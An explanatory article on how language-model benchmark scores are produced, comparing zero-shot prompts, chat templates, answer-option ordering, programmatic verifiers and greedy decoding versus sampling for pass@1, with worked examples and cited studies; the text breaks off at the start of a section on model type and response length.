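# Fair zero-shot evaluation of language models: greedy decoding, programmatic verifiers and pass@1

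## How a benchmark score is produced

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of questions and a procedure that turns a model's responses into a score, usually the percentage of questions it answered correctly. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, and researchers use them to argue that a new training method works. A score depends on both the model and the protocol, which is everything the testers fix before the test begins: the questions, the prompt, how the model generates text, the marking rule and the statistic they report.

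One protocol has become a common default for mathematics, science and programming questions. The testers give the model each question with instructions but no solved examples (a zero-shot prompt). The model generates one response with the randomness switched off (greedy decoding). A program called a verifier marks the response right or wrong, and the testers report the share of questions the model got right on a single try (pass@1). Each of these choices has common alternatives that can give the same model a different score.

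### One question, from dataset to score

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a contest for strong high-school students in the United States. It has two papers of 15 questions each year, and every answer is an integer from 0 to 999. An easy AIME-style question is to find the sum of all integer bases b greater than 9 for which 17 in base b divides 97 in base b. This means that b + 7 must divide 9b + 7. Because 9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56, that happens exactly when b + 7 divides 56. The only bases greater than 9 that work are 21 and 49, so the answer is 70.

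Each question in a dataset has two fields, the text and the reference answer, and both must be correct. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) describes a testing project that takes its problems from newly held contests, because models train on huge amounts of web text, which may well include the questions and answers from old contests. The team checked each problem by hand for typing errors before running any model on it.

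Test software then assembles the prompt by joining the question to a few lines of instructions. MathArena's instructions tell the model to put its final answer in a box, using the LaTeX command for one. A few-shot prompt also includes several solved problems, which a zero-shot prompt omits. The software wraps the message in the chat template, the special tokens and layout used for messages in the model's training. Small changes in wording or layout can shift a score by several points.

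Now the model generates its response. Models work with tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a common word, a fragment of a rarer one or a few digits. The inference engine, which is the software that runs the model, feeds in the tokens of the prompt, and the model computes a number $z_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns these numbers into probabilities for the next token:

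$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature. The engine picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation with the longer text. It stops when it picks a token that marks the end of the response, or when the response reaches the token limit that the testers set.

Suppose the response so far ends with "so b + 7 must divide", and that at temperature 1 the model gives "56" a probability of 70%, "9" a probability of 20% and "63" a probability of 10%. (These figures are invented, and a real vocabulary is far larger.) Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results, so "56" rises to about 91% and "63" falls below 2%. Raising it to 2 flattens the distribution, and "56" drops to 52%. With top-p, the engine ranks the tokens, keeps the shortest list whose probabilities add up to at least p, and discards the rest. If top-p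 is 0.8, it keeps "56" and "9" and discards "63". Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, "56", every time. Testers usually request it by setting the temperature to 0, which engines treat as a special case because the formula would divide by zero.

The model normally writes out its working, or chain of thought, before its answer. This helps because each new token depends on all the text before it, so later steps can use results the model has already written down. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) measured the effect on school arithmetic. A model with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6% of the problems when it wrote out full solutions, and 5.2% when trained to give the answer directly. (The "verifiers" in the title are models that rank candidate solutions, quite unlike a marking program.) Developers train reasoning models to write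 a much longer chain of thought before answering, often with checks and fresh starts, and it can run to tens of thousands of tokens. Balunovic and colleagues left non-reasoning models off their leaderboard because those models consistently scored lower.

The response to the base question contains 56, 21, 49 and 70, and the verifier has to identify which is the final answer. This step is called answer extraction, and it is why the final answer goes in a box. MathArena's parser converts the contents of the box into an expression in SymPy, a Python library for algebra, and tests whether it equals the reference answer. A verifier that compared raw text would treat "070", which is how contestants write this answer on the AIME form, as different from "70". The response scores 1 if its answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise. The verifier doesn't grade the working, so a lucky guess scores as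 much as a sound derivation.

The last step is to average the marks across questions. A model that gets 24 of the year's 30 questions right scores 80%, and each question is worth 3.3 percentage points. Balunovic and colleagues sampled four responses per question and averaged the marks, so their score for the same contest is based on 120 verdicts. Both procedures estimate pass@1, the probability that a single sample is correct, averaged over the questions. With sampling, the probability for any one question can be anywhere from 0 to 1, but with greedy decoding it should be either 0 or 1 because the engine should generate the same response each time.

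### What the benchmarks contain

Most tasks people give language models don't have a single number as the answer. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) drew on their experience maintaining a widely used testing library. They identified the main difficulty as recognising when two differently worded answers express the same idea, because the best automatic tools for this are themselves language models, the kind of system being tested. Testers can pay experts to mark the answers, use a language model as the grader, or restrict the answers so that a simple program can check them. The benchmarks below all restrict the answers.

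| Benchmark | Questions | Required answer |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (test set) | 1,319 | a number |
| MATH-500 | 500 | a number or mathematical expression |
| AIME | 30 a year | an integer from 0 to 999 |
| AMC'23 | 40 | a number |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | one of four options |
| HumanEval | 164 | a Python function |
| LiveCodeBench | 511 in May 2024, with more added since | a program |

GSM8K is a collection of school word problems that Cobbe and colleagues built for their experiments. In one, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them among 16 people. The problems take two to eight steps, and the researchers estimated that fewer than 2% contain errors serious enough to break them. They rounded the size of the test set to a thousand; the exact figure comes from *MTMT* (2024), a paper on prompting methods that used the whole set.

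MATH-500 is a subset of the MATH benchmark of competition problems, which had 5,000 test questions. To get more training problems, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (OpenAI, 2023) moved 4,500 of the test questions into its training data and kept 500, chosen uniformly at random, for testing. The sample matched the full test set in subject and difficulty, and running it takes a tenth of the compute. AMC'23 comes from the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions, through which students qualify for the AIME.

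GPQA consists of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which specialists wrote so that a web search would not reveal the answers. Its most selective subset, Diamond, keeps the questions that both expert validators answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). Blind guessing scores 25%. *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, reports that experts score 65% and non-experts 34% on Diamond, whereas *Sanity Checks* reports the same figures for the full 448 questions. The second is more plausible, because 65% would be oddly low for experts on questions chosen because experts had answered them correctly.

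For coding benchmarks, the verifier runs the model's program on test inputs, because many different programs can do the same job and there is no reference answer to compare with. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021) introduced HumanEval for this purpose. Each problem gives the first line of a Python function and a description of what it should do, such as adding up the odd numbers in even positions of a list, and the model writes the rest. Each problem has an average of 7.7 tests, which decide the mark. The researchers wrote all 164 problems by hand because their model had trained on a large part of the code on GitHub, which includes many solutions to public programming exercises.

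Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) address the same worry in *LiveCodeBench* by adding new problems. They collected contest problems from three programming websites and recorded their dates, so testers can limit a comparison to problems that appeared after a model's training data ends. They found that some models' scores dropped sharply on LeetCode problems from after that point, which suggests that those models had trained on earlier ones. Each problem has about 17 tests, and a program has to pass them all. Because the collection keeps growing, a LiveCodeBench score means little without the dates of the problems used.

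### How the protocol became common

Researchers gradually combined zero-shot prompts, greedy decoding and pass@1. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues took one sample per question at temperature 0 and checked only the final answer, but they had first trained their models on GSM8K's training problems. That same year, Chen and colleagues made pass@1 a standard statistic for code, but instead of using greedy decoding, they drew 200 samples per problem with top-p at 0.95. For one of their models, the best temperature for pass@1 was 0.2.

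The most obvious reason greedy decoding spread is that it takes less computation. The developers of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, sampled 64 responses to every AIME question. For one year's contest that makes 1,920 responses, each up to 32,768 tokens long, while greedy decoding needs only 30. Greedy decoding also seems to make a result repeatable. It involves no random sampling, so a second laboratory with the same model and prompt should get the same text, although in practice it sometimes does not.

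Leaving out solved examples means that nobody has to choose them and defend the choice. Biderman and colleagues point out that this choice alone can change a model's score considerably. Early models needed examples to pick up the format of the task, but later models trained to follow instructions can mostly manage from a description. The verifier replaces human marking, which is slow and expensive and would have to be repeated for every new model.

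The default never became universal, even among open reasoning models. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar et al., 2025) tabulates the settings that developers of 21 such models used for their AIME 2024 scores. Five models ran at temperature 0, three of them with a single response per question. Eleven ran at temperature 0.6 with top-p at 0.95, and their developers averaged over 5 to 64 responses per question. All these results appear under the same label, pass@1 on AIME 2024.

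### Where these benchmarks stand now

Most of these tests can no longer separate the strongest models. In 2025, Balunovic and colleagues described GSM8K and MATH as largely saturated, meaning that top scores were too close to the ceiling to distinguish good models. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), the follow-up paper on MathArena, reported that GPT-5.5 scored 97% on AIME 2026 and concluded that the contest could no longer distinguish frontier models. According to the paper, its remaining uses are testing smaller models and measuring whether a new training method helps. These uses still matter because much academic work consists of such comparisons.

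*Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology page of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks models, now lists MATH-500, AIME 2025, GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench under "Legacy Evaluations". The list also includes the original version of Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder collection of expert questions from 2025. Models soon score well even on harder tests. In August 2025 the MathArena team built Apex from 12 contest problems that four leading models had each failed on all four attempts. By May 2026 the best model scored 80% on it.

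The successor benchmarks still require someone to choose a prompt, a temperature, a token limit and a marking rule for each. Of the nine tests in version 5.0 of Artificial Analysis' index, four are still scored by pass@1. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks that a model carries out on a computer's command line, and Terminal-Bench-Science has 70; the company runs each of them three times. It uses 40 questions from the physics benchmark CritPt, with five runs, so each question is worth 2.5 points, close to the 3.3 points for an AIME question. HLE-Diamond, a refined version of Humanity's Last Exam, has 1,000 questions and gets one run, with a language model as the grader.

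How much such a choice matters depends first on whether it changes every model's score by the same amount. If greedy decoding lowered each model's score by two points, published scores would all be slightly low, but comparisons between models would still hold. If it lowered one model's score by six points and left another's unchanged, a four-point lead could become a two-point deficit. A setting changes the order of the models only if it affects them unevenly and their scores were already close. Biderman and colleagues found that this can happen with prompts, since the better of two common styles differed from one model to the next and the ranking changed with the style used.

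## Zero-shot prompts, chat templates and answer options

A zero-shot prompt contains no solved examples, so testers do not have to choose which ones to include or how to order them. Choosing and ordering four examples from a pool of 100 would allow about 94 million different prompts. Testers still have to decide how to word the instructions, what form the answer should take, which chat template to use and, on multiple-choice tests, how to order the options.

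### Solved examples and instructions

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) compared zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot prompts on GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters. The few-shot prompts held as many solved examples as would fit, usually 10 to 100. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with a few-shot prompt. The gap between the settings often grew with model size.

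The researchers called the zero-shot setting "unfairly hard" in some cases, because even a person may not know what the tester wants. Someone who hears "make a table of world records for the 200m dash" doesn't know which columns to include. But they also thought that giving one example, or sometimes none, was the fairest comparison with people, who often get only an instruction.

GPT-3 was a base model, trained only to predict the next token in a large body of text. Given only an exam question, such a model may well continue with another question, because exam papers list one question after another. Solved examples prevent this by setting up a pattern of questions and answers, so the most likely continuation is another answer in the same form. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes few-shot prompting as this kind of pattern completion, and adds that later training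 on human feedback particularly improves zero-shot performance. Few-shot prompts are still usually the better choice for base models. A low zero-shot score from a base model could mean that it can't do the mathematics, or only that it continued the text with something other than an answer.

Instructions can also partly replace examples. Kojima (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, added "Let's think step by step" before each answer and changed nothing else from task to task. This prompt scored significantly higher than plain zero-shot prompts on arithmetic (including GSM8K), symbol puzzles and logic problems, so the plain zero-shot scores had understated what the models could do. Reasoning models now write out their working without this instruction, although many test prompts still include it.

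### One question under three prompts

The AIME-style question about number bases can reach a model in at least three forms.

| Prompt | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Bare question | "Find the sum of all integer bases b greater than 9 for which 17 in base b divides 97 in base b." |
| Chat template only | A marker for the start of the text, a marker that opens the user's turn, the question, and a marker that opens the assistant's turn |
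| Template plus mathematics instruction | The same markers and question, with an instruction to think step by step and finish with a line that gives the answer in a box |

The bare question ends with a full stop, and nothing in it indicates what kind of text comes next. During the model's later training, an answer always followed the last marker in the second prompt, so an answer is by far the most likely continuation of that prompt. The third prompt also specifies where the answer goes, because a verifier may miss a correct answer in an unexpected format.

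Hochlehnert and colleagues compared these three prompts on mathematics benchmarks, and models did best with the third. Leaving out the template lowered scores, most consistently for instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow requests.

Some base models behave in the opposite way. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave several base models 500 problems from the MATH training set and had another model judge whether each response tried to answer the problem or just continued the text. The Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often with a suitable template, while the Qwen2.5 models answered every time without any template. The researchers then scored two Qwen2.5-Math models under four prompts, using greedy decoding and a limit of 3,000 tokens. The averages below cover five mathematics benchmarks, including AIME 2024 and MATH-500.

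| Prompt | 1.5B model, MATH-500 | 1.5B model, average | 7B model, MATH-500 | 7B model, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four solved examples | 50.4 | 19.7 | 61.6 | 23.8 |
| R1 template | 21.2 | 7.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen template | 33.0 | 24.2 | 50.6 | 26.5 |
| No template | 61.8 | 33.1 | 69.0 | 38.2 |

DeepSeek's R1 template describes in ordinary words a conversation in which an assistant thinks and then answers, with a pair of tags around each part. The Qwen template uses special tokens and asks for step-by-step reasoning and a boxed answer. The larger model scored 0.0% on MATH-500 with the R1 template and 69.0% with no template. The weights were the same, so the 0.0% can't be a measure of mathematical ability. The model almost certainly failed to produce an answer that the verifier could mark.

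Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers included questions joined directly to their answers in the pretraining text, which would make a bare question the familiar format for these models. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) likewise attributes the models' ability to follow instructions to the large amount of synthetic data in their pretraining. In either case, the label "base model" doesn't reliably indicate which prompt will work, and testing a base model with the wrong prompt makes any later training look more effective than it was.

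The results for instruction-tuned and base models are consistent if performance depends on how closely the prompt matches the text a model saw in training. A fair test therefore gives every model the same question and instruction, wrapped in that model's own template. Sending every model an identical string would favour whichever model had trained on that layout. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), for example, used the Qwen template for models with special chat tokens and the plain-text R1 template for Llama-3.1-8B, which has none.

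### Dataset version and instruction position

Even with the right template, laboratories' prompts differ in small ways. Sun, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation is All You Need*, measured the effects of several of these differences by changing one setting at a time. They tested 20 open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and averaged over 64 samples per question.

They first compared versions of the dataset. Some AIME questions come with a diagram, which text versions of the contest handle differently. One 2025 question asks how many ways there are to colour the 12 segments of a two-by-two grid red or blue so that each small square has two sides of each colour. One version of the dataset includes a sample colouring, written in the code of a drawing language. Another omits it because it isn't needed to solve the problem. Switching between versions changed scores by up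 to 3.9 points, slightly more than one AIME question is worth, and models usually did better with the full diagrams. Two papers that report results on "AIME 2025" may therefore have given their models different text.

Moving the instruction from after the question to before it mattered less. For the four DeepSeek models that were the main focus, the score changed by no more than 2 points. Across all 20 models and both years of the AIME, it changed by more than 2 points in 3 of 40 comparisons, and the largest change was 3.0 points. Scores were generally slightly higher with the instruction after the question.

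Some of these differences are probably luck. The smallest DeepSeek model's score on AIME 2024 had a standard deviation of about 6 points from one run to the next. Averaging 64 runs cuts that to about 0.7 points, and the difference between two such averages has an uncertainty of about 1 point. Most effects of instruction position are too small to distinguish from chance, but a difference of 3.9 points is hard to explain by chance. Sun and colleagues also reran the unchanged set-up, and 18 of the 20 models got the same AIME 2024 score to a tenth of a point. Fresh random samples would hardly ever agree so closely, so the reruns probably reused the same random numbers, which would make them understate the noise.

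### The order of the options

The official GPQA Diamond dataset doesn't fix the order of the four options, and some open-source test software always puts the correct answer at A. Sun and colleagues started from that arrangement and varied it in two ways.

In one set of tests, the letters stayed in order and the correct answer moved from A to B, C or D, or to a random position. This changed scores by 1.1 to 12.4 points, and by more than 5 points for 12 of the 20 models. Scores for models with at least 14 billion parameters changed by at most 6.1 points. In the other set, the correct answer stayed first but the letters were listed out of sequence, for example B, A, C, D. This changed scores by 5.0 to 16.0 points. The second range is less relevant to published results, since few testers would print B before A.

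The DeepSeek models consistently scored highest on GPQA Diamond when the correct answer was at A, and those scores were 2.2 to 6.5 points above the ones DeepSeek had published. On AIME 2024, which has no answer options, the same team's scores for the same models were within 2.3 points of DeepSeek's, some higher and some lower. The position of the answer is therefore a likely cause of the GPQA gap, though other differences between the two set-ups could have contributed.

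Always putting the correct answer at A is a flaw because it rewards a preference for a letter as if it were knowledge. A program that printed "A" every time would score 100%. As an invented example, suppose a model knows the answer to 60% of the questions and guesses on the rest, choosing A for 40% of its guesses and B, C and D for 20% each. It scores 60 + 0.4 × 40 = 76% if the correct answer is always at A, 68% if it is always at D, and 70% if the answers are spread evenly. A second model with the same knowledge but an equally strong preference for D would score 68% when the answer is always at A, 8 points below the first model.

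The simplest remedy is to shuffle the options of each question once, save the result, and use that file for every model. If each model gets its own shuffle, some of the difference between their scores will come from the order of the options. A plain shuffle of 198 questions also won't put exactly a quarter of the correct answers at each letter. The number at A will typically be within about six of 49.5, so testers may prefer to give each letter a nearly equal number of correct answers and choose at random which questions get which letter.

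If the tester can collect four responses per question, rotating the options is better still. The tester presents them as 1-2-3-4, then 2-3-4-1, 3-4-1-2 and 4-1-2-3, and averages the four scores. The correct answer appears once under each letter, so a fixed preference for one letter can't raise or lower the average. For GPQA Diamond, this takes 792 responses.

### How sensitive current models are to wording

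Researchers disagree about how much prompt wording matters, partly because they have graded answers differently. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) ran seven models on six benchmarks, each with 12 differently worded templates and greedy decoding. They graded the answers first with traditional automatic methods and then with a language model.

The traditional method for scoring multiple-choice questions compares the probabilities that the model gives to the listed options and takes the highest, so the model never writes an answer. Scored this way, Google's Gemma-2 got anywhere from 25% to 90% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points across templates. When the model wrote out its answers and the grader marked them, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The ranking of the four open models also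 varied less between templates. The average rank correlation between pairs of templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means that two templates put the models in the same order and a value near 0 means that the orders are unrelated.

A sound rule-based verifier can also give this stability. On MATH, Hua and colleagues used one that compares expressions with SymPy, as MathArena's does, and it gave a rank correlation of 0.96, the same as the model grader. On GPQA Diamond, the correlation for the four open models rose only from 0.15 to 0.50, perhaps because their scores on such a hard test were too close for the order to hold.

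Human markers then checked a sample of 50 questions from each benchmark. The verdict was the same under all 12 templates for 68% of the questions on MATH and only 52% on GPQA Diamond. Individual answers often change with the wording, but the gains and losses mostly cancel in the total score, and they cancel more fully on larger benchmarks. In an extreme case where the wording decides a third of the answers as if by coin toss, the total would typically move by about 1.3 percentage points on a 500-question benchmark and about 5 on a 30-question AIME.

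Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) were more pessimistic in *Brittlebench*. They tested two commercial models from 2025 and six open ones on prompts changed in ways that kept the correct answer the same, such as typing errors, stray characters around the prompt and paraphrases. The table gives the drop in score from the original prompt to the worst change of each type, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

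| Change to the prompt | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | Six open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors, split words and similar | 6.5 points | 9.3 points | 7.1 to 9.4 points |
| Added spaces, quotation marks or newlines | 1.9 points | 0.8 points | 5.4 to 21.6 points |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 points | 5.7 points | 0 to 1.2 points |

The top row matters for studying how models cope with careless users, but much less for a benchmark whose makers proofread it. The middle row is more worrying for testers, because software can easily add a newline or a pair of quotation marks without anyone noticing. Paraphrasing, which is closest to the choice a tester makes when writing an instruction, did little harm except to GPT-5. These figures probably exaggerate the typical effect, since each is the worst result from several changes and comes from a single run, so some of the drop may be random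 variation.

The researchers also told the models to give only the letter of the answer, unlike tests that let a model reason at length. In a separate test with typing errors, missing words and extra spaces, however, reasoning made Claude Opus 4.5 only slightly steadier. Its average drop was 2.8 points without a chain of thought and 2.4 points with one.

Romanou and colleagues report that a single change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. Rankings were much more stable in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025), which tested 34 models on multiple-choice questions in the original wording and in five paraphrases. Most models scored lower on the paraphrases, and the same model gave more than one answer to between 15% and 30% of questions. But the order of the models hardly changed. The rank correlation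 was above 0.9 on every benchmark, though it was calculated with a different formula from the one Hua and colleagues used.

The two findings are compatible. The 34 models had average scores from 24% to 87%, so a change of a few points can alter their order only slightly. With six models, a single swap between neighbours counts as a new ranking. Most published comparisons are between models with similar scores, so the result for six models is the more relevant warning.

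Some evidence suggests that stronger models answer more consistently when a question is reworded. *CombEval* (2026), a benchmark of counting problems, found that every model tested scored about the same on the original questions as on reworded versions. The share of questions that a model got right in both versions was clearly lower than its score on either version alone for DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, but only 0.76% lower for GPT-5.5. This gap could also come from randomness in a model's answers, which will sometimes make it miss one of two attempts at the same question.

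Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 50 open models in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* and found that prompt sensitivity was lower in larger models, in fine-tuned models and with few-shot prompts. They measured how changes in the prompt altered the contributions of groups of words to the model's output, so their result doesn't translate directly into benchmark points.

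A model whose scores change little with the prompt on one test may be more sensitive on another. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) reports that the type of prompt had a statistically significant effect for every pairing of model and dataset, and that the pattern varied between pairings. A statistically significant effect is unlikely to be due to chance, but it can be small. Because the pattern varies, a tester can't measure a model's sensitivity to prompts on school science questions and assume the result holds for competition mathematics.

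### One prompt or several

A single fixed prompt takes little compute, and other laboratories can copy it exactly. With a sound verifier and the model's own template, changing the wording often moves a score by less than the randomness in a small benchmark does. But results from a single prompt can't show whether the wording has a larger effect, or whether it happens to suit one model.

Averaging over several prompts helps only if they all set the same task. The five prompts in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) include a paraphrase, a version with three solved examples, a chain-of-thought prompt and one with no instruction. That range is useful for finding where a model fails, but an average over all five would be hard to interpret because it would mix the effect of wording with the effects of examples and of space to reason. For a benchmark score, it makes more sense to vary the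 wording and keep the answer format, chat template and token limit the same.

Testing several prompts needn't require more responses. A tester who plans to draw four samples from one prompt for each of 30 AIME questions can instead draw one sample from each of four prompts, and still generate 120 responses. The case for several prompts is stronger with greedy decoding, because repeating one prompt should produce the same response, while a new wording gives the model a separate attempt. Publishing the score for each wording next to the average lets readers see whether one model leads under all of them.

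Testers should choose the wordings before they see any scores. Picking the best of 12 afterwards raises the score by about 1.6 standard deviations on average, even if no wording is really better than the others. Hua and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 0.5 points across wordings for Gemma-2, so picking the best would add only 0.8 points. With a standard deviation of 3 points, it would add almost 5.

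## Greedy decoding compared with sampling

Even with a fixed prompt, a model can answer a question in many ways, and the decoding settings determine which response the verifier marks. Greedy decoding produces a single response, while sampling draws responses at random, so repeated samples show how often the model gets a question right. Experiments have given conflicting results about which method scores higher, probably in large part because of looping, where a model repeats the same text until it reaches its token limit.

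### Temperature zero and the most probable token

The softmax formula from the first section divides each token's number, $z_i$, by the temperature $T$ before turning the numbers into probabilities. To see what happens as $T$ approaches zero, compare the probability of the top token $a$ with that of any other token $b$. The sum in the formula cancels, which leaves

$$\frac{p_a(T)}{p_b(T)} = e^{(z_a - z_b)/T}$$

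Since $z_a$ is larger than $z_b$, the exponent grows without limit as $T$ shrinks. Suppose the two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40% at temperature 1, a ratio of 1.5 to 1. The ratio is 7.6 to 1 at temperature 0.2 and 58 to 1 at temperature 0.1. In the limit the top token has a probability of 1 and every other token has a probability of 0, which is greedy decoding. (If two tokens tie exactly for first place, the formula splits the probability between them and the engine needs a rule for choosing one.)

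Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step and never looks ahead, so it can miss the most probable response. Suppose the first token is "Let" with a probability of 60% or "Since" with a probability of 40%. The most probable continuation has a probability of 40% after "Let" and 90% after "Since". Greedy decoding picks "Let" and produces a response with a probability of 0.6 × 0.4 = 24%, while the most probable response that starts with "Since" has a probability of 0.4 × 0.9 = 36%.

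The most probable response doesn't always contain the most probable answer, because several responses can reach the same answer. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of writing a derivation that ends in 49, and a 30% chance of writing each of two others that end in 70. If each derivation starts with a different token, greedy decoding always gives 49, but 60% of samples give 70.

### What a greedy score measures

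For each question, a greedy score records whether a single path led to the right answer, while a sampled score estimates how often the model's paths do. The two scores can be far apart. In a simplified case, suppose that each answer depends on one choice between two steps in the working, only one of which leads to the right answer, and that greedy decoding takes the more likely step. The greedy score is then 1 for every question where the model's probability of success is above one half, and 0 where it is below.

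Model X has a success probability of 0.6 on eight questions and 0.1 on two. Sampling at temperature 1 gives it an average score of (8 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.1)/10 = 50%, and greedy decoding gives it 80%. Model Y has a success probability of 0.45 on eight questions and 0.9 on two. Its average score is (8 × 0.45 + 2 × 0.9)/10 = 54% with sampling and 20% with greedy decoding. For both models, sampling at a temperature between 0 and 1 gives a score between these two values.

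| | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 0.2 | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 50% | 56% | 71% | 80% |
| Model Y | 54% | 52% | 41% | 20% |

Sampling at temperature 1 puts Y ahead by 4 points, while greedy decoding puts X ahead by 60. Both results are correct for their settings, and the greedy result is the relevant one for someone who plans to run the models at temperature 0. But as estimates of the average success rate at temperature 1, the greedy scores are off by 30 and 34 points. Repeating the greedy run wouldn't help, because it should produce the same ten responses. Real benchmarks contain questions with success rates above and below one half, so many of these errors cancel, though not necessarily to the same extent for every model.

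### Experiments in which greedy decoding scored higher

Song, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared greedy decoding with sampling on seven benchmarks in *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*. For GSM8K and HumanEval, they drew 128 samples per question with temperature and top-p both set to 1.0. Every model they tested was a chat or instruction-tuned model of the time, and each scored higher on both of these benchmarks with greedy decoding.

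| Model | GSM8K, greedy | GSM8K, sampled | HumanEval, greedy | HumanEval, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 84.5 | 83.8 | 89.6 | 84.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 67.6 | 64.4 | 58.5 | 31.8 |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 74.5 | 73.1 | 48.2 | 35.7 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 82.9 | 81.0 | 55.5 | 36.4 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 85.4 | 81.7 | 64.6 | 49.3 |
| Qwen2-7B | 83.5 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 48.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 45.9 | 42.0 | 37.8 | 25.9 |

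The gap between greedy decoding and sampling ranged from 0.7 to 11.5 points on GSM8K and from 5.5 to 26.7 on HumanEval, and it varied enough between models to change their ranking. On GSM8K, Qwen2-7B led Yi-1.5-6B by 9 points with greedy decoding but trailed it by 1 with sampling. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the two methods' scores were never more than 3 points apart, and Llama-3-8B did better with sampling. The main exception to the overall pattern was AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests, where sampling usually did slightly better.

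Greedy decoding can help a model that fails on most questions when sampled, although the example of the fork suggests it should help models that succeed on most questions and hurt the rest. Llama-3-8B solved 31.8% of HumanEval problems on average when sampled and 58.5% with greedy decoding. The fork has only two branches, so it leaves out the variety of wrong answers. If 30% of a model's samples are correct and the other 70% fail in dozens of different ways, the correct program can easily be the one greedy decoding produces.

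The sampling runs also used a temperature and top-p of 1.0, which let the engine pick any token in the vocabulary, however improbable. A single wrong character can break a program, so the gap would probably have been smaller at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, settings that many developers of reasoning models use. When Song and colleagues raised the temperature to 1.5, Llama-3-8B solved few, if any, problems on either benchmark.

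A single correct greedy response can be weak evidence that a model can solve a problem. In one GSM8K question, Manny has signed up for ten karate classes for $60, and his parents won't sign him up again if they end up paying more than $10 per class. He must attend at least six, so he can miss four. Qwen2-7B answered 4 with greedy decoding, but 89% of its 128 sampled responses were wrong. The researchers present the question as one that greedy decoding solved. However, the greedy response divides $60 by ten classes to get $6 per class, then subtracts that 6 from 10. This working is faulty because the units make no sense, but the verifier gives full marks because it checks only the number.

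In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) found a smaller gap on GSM8K. They studied checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, saved during reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. To check that their results didn't depend on the protocol, they tested five checkpoints on 200 questions with a zero-shot prompt, first greedily and then at temperature 0.8.

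| Training step | 200 | 800 | 1,400 | 2,000 | 2,600 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 62.5 | 64.5 | 65.5 | 66.0 | 64.5 | 64.6 |
| Temperature 0.8 | 59.5 | 61.0 | 58.0 | 64.0 | 65.0 | 61.5 |

Greedy decoding scored about 3 points higher on average, which the researchers attribute to sampling occasionally picking a worse token. Scores rose over training with both methods, as they conclude, but the gain from the first step to the last was 2.0 points with greedy decoding and 5.5 with sampling. By the last step, the gap between the methods had disappeared. With only 200 questions, differences of this size could be due to chance. In the paper's main experiment, which drew many samples per question, the gain was 3.3 points.

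### Experiments in which higher temperatures scored higher

Hochlehnert and colleagues found the opposite pattern in nine open reasoning models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. They raised the temperature from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, with top-p at 0.9, and tested the models on AIME 2024, AMC'23 and MATH-500. Higher temperatures gave the best scores on all three benchmarks, though individual runs also varied more. Changing the temperature moved a model's average score by up to 15 points.

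A second sweep raised top-p from 0 to 1 with the temperature fixed at 0.8. Higher values generally improved scores without reducing stability, and the average score changed by up to 8 points. A top-p close to zero leaves only the most probable token, so both sweeps range from roughly greedy decoding to ordinary sampling.

Part of this movement is noise. The AIME score of a model like this typically has a standard deviation of about 5 points across runs. The researchers averaged ten runs at each setting, which reduces that to about 1.6 points. Even if the setting had no effect, the highest and lowest of 11 such averages would typically be about 5 points apart, and the largest such gap among nine models would be closer to 7. Chance could therefore explain most of the 8-point movement with top-p, but it is unlikely to explain the 15-point movement with temperature.

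The nine models are also closely related. Six are DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B or further-trained versions of it, and the other three were also trained on reasoning text generated by DeepSeek-R1. Training a smaller model on a larger model's output is called distillation. The result is strong evidence about small distilled models but weaker evidence about reasoning models in general.

### Model type and response length

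The conflicting studies used different kinds of models, and their responses differed greatly in length.

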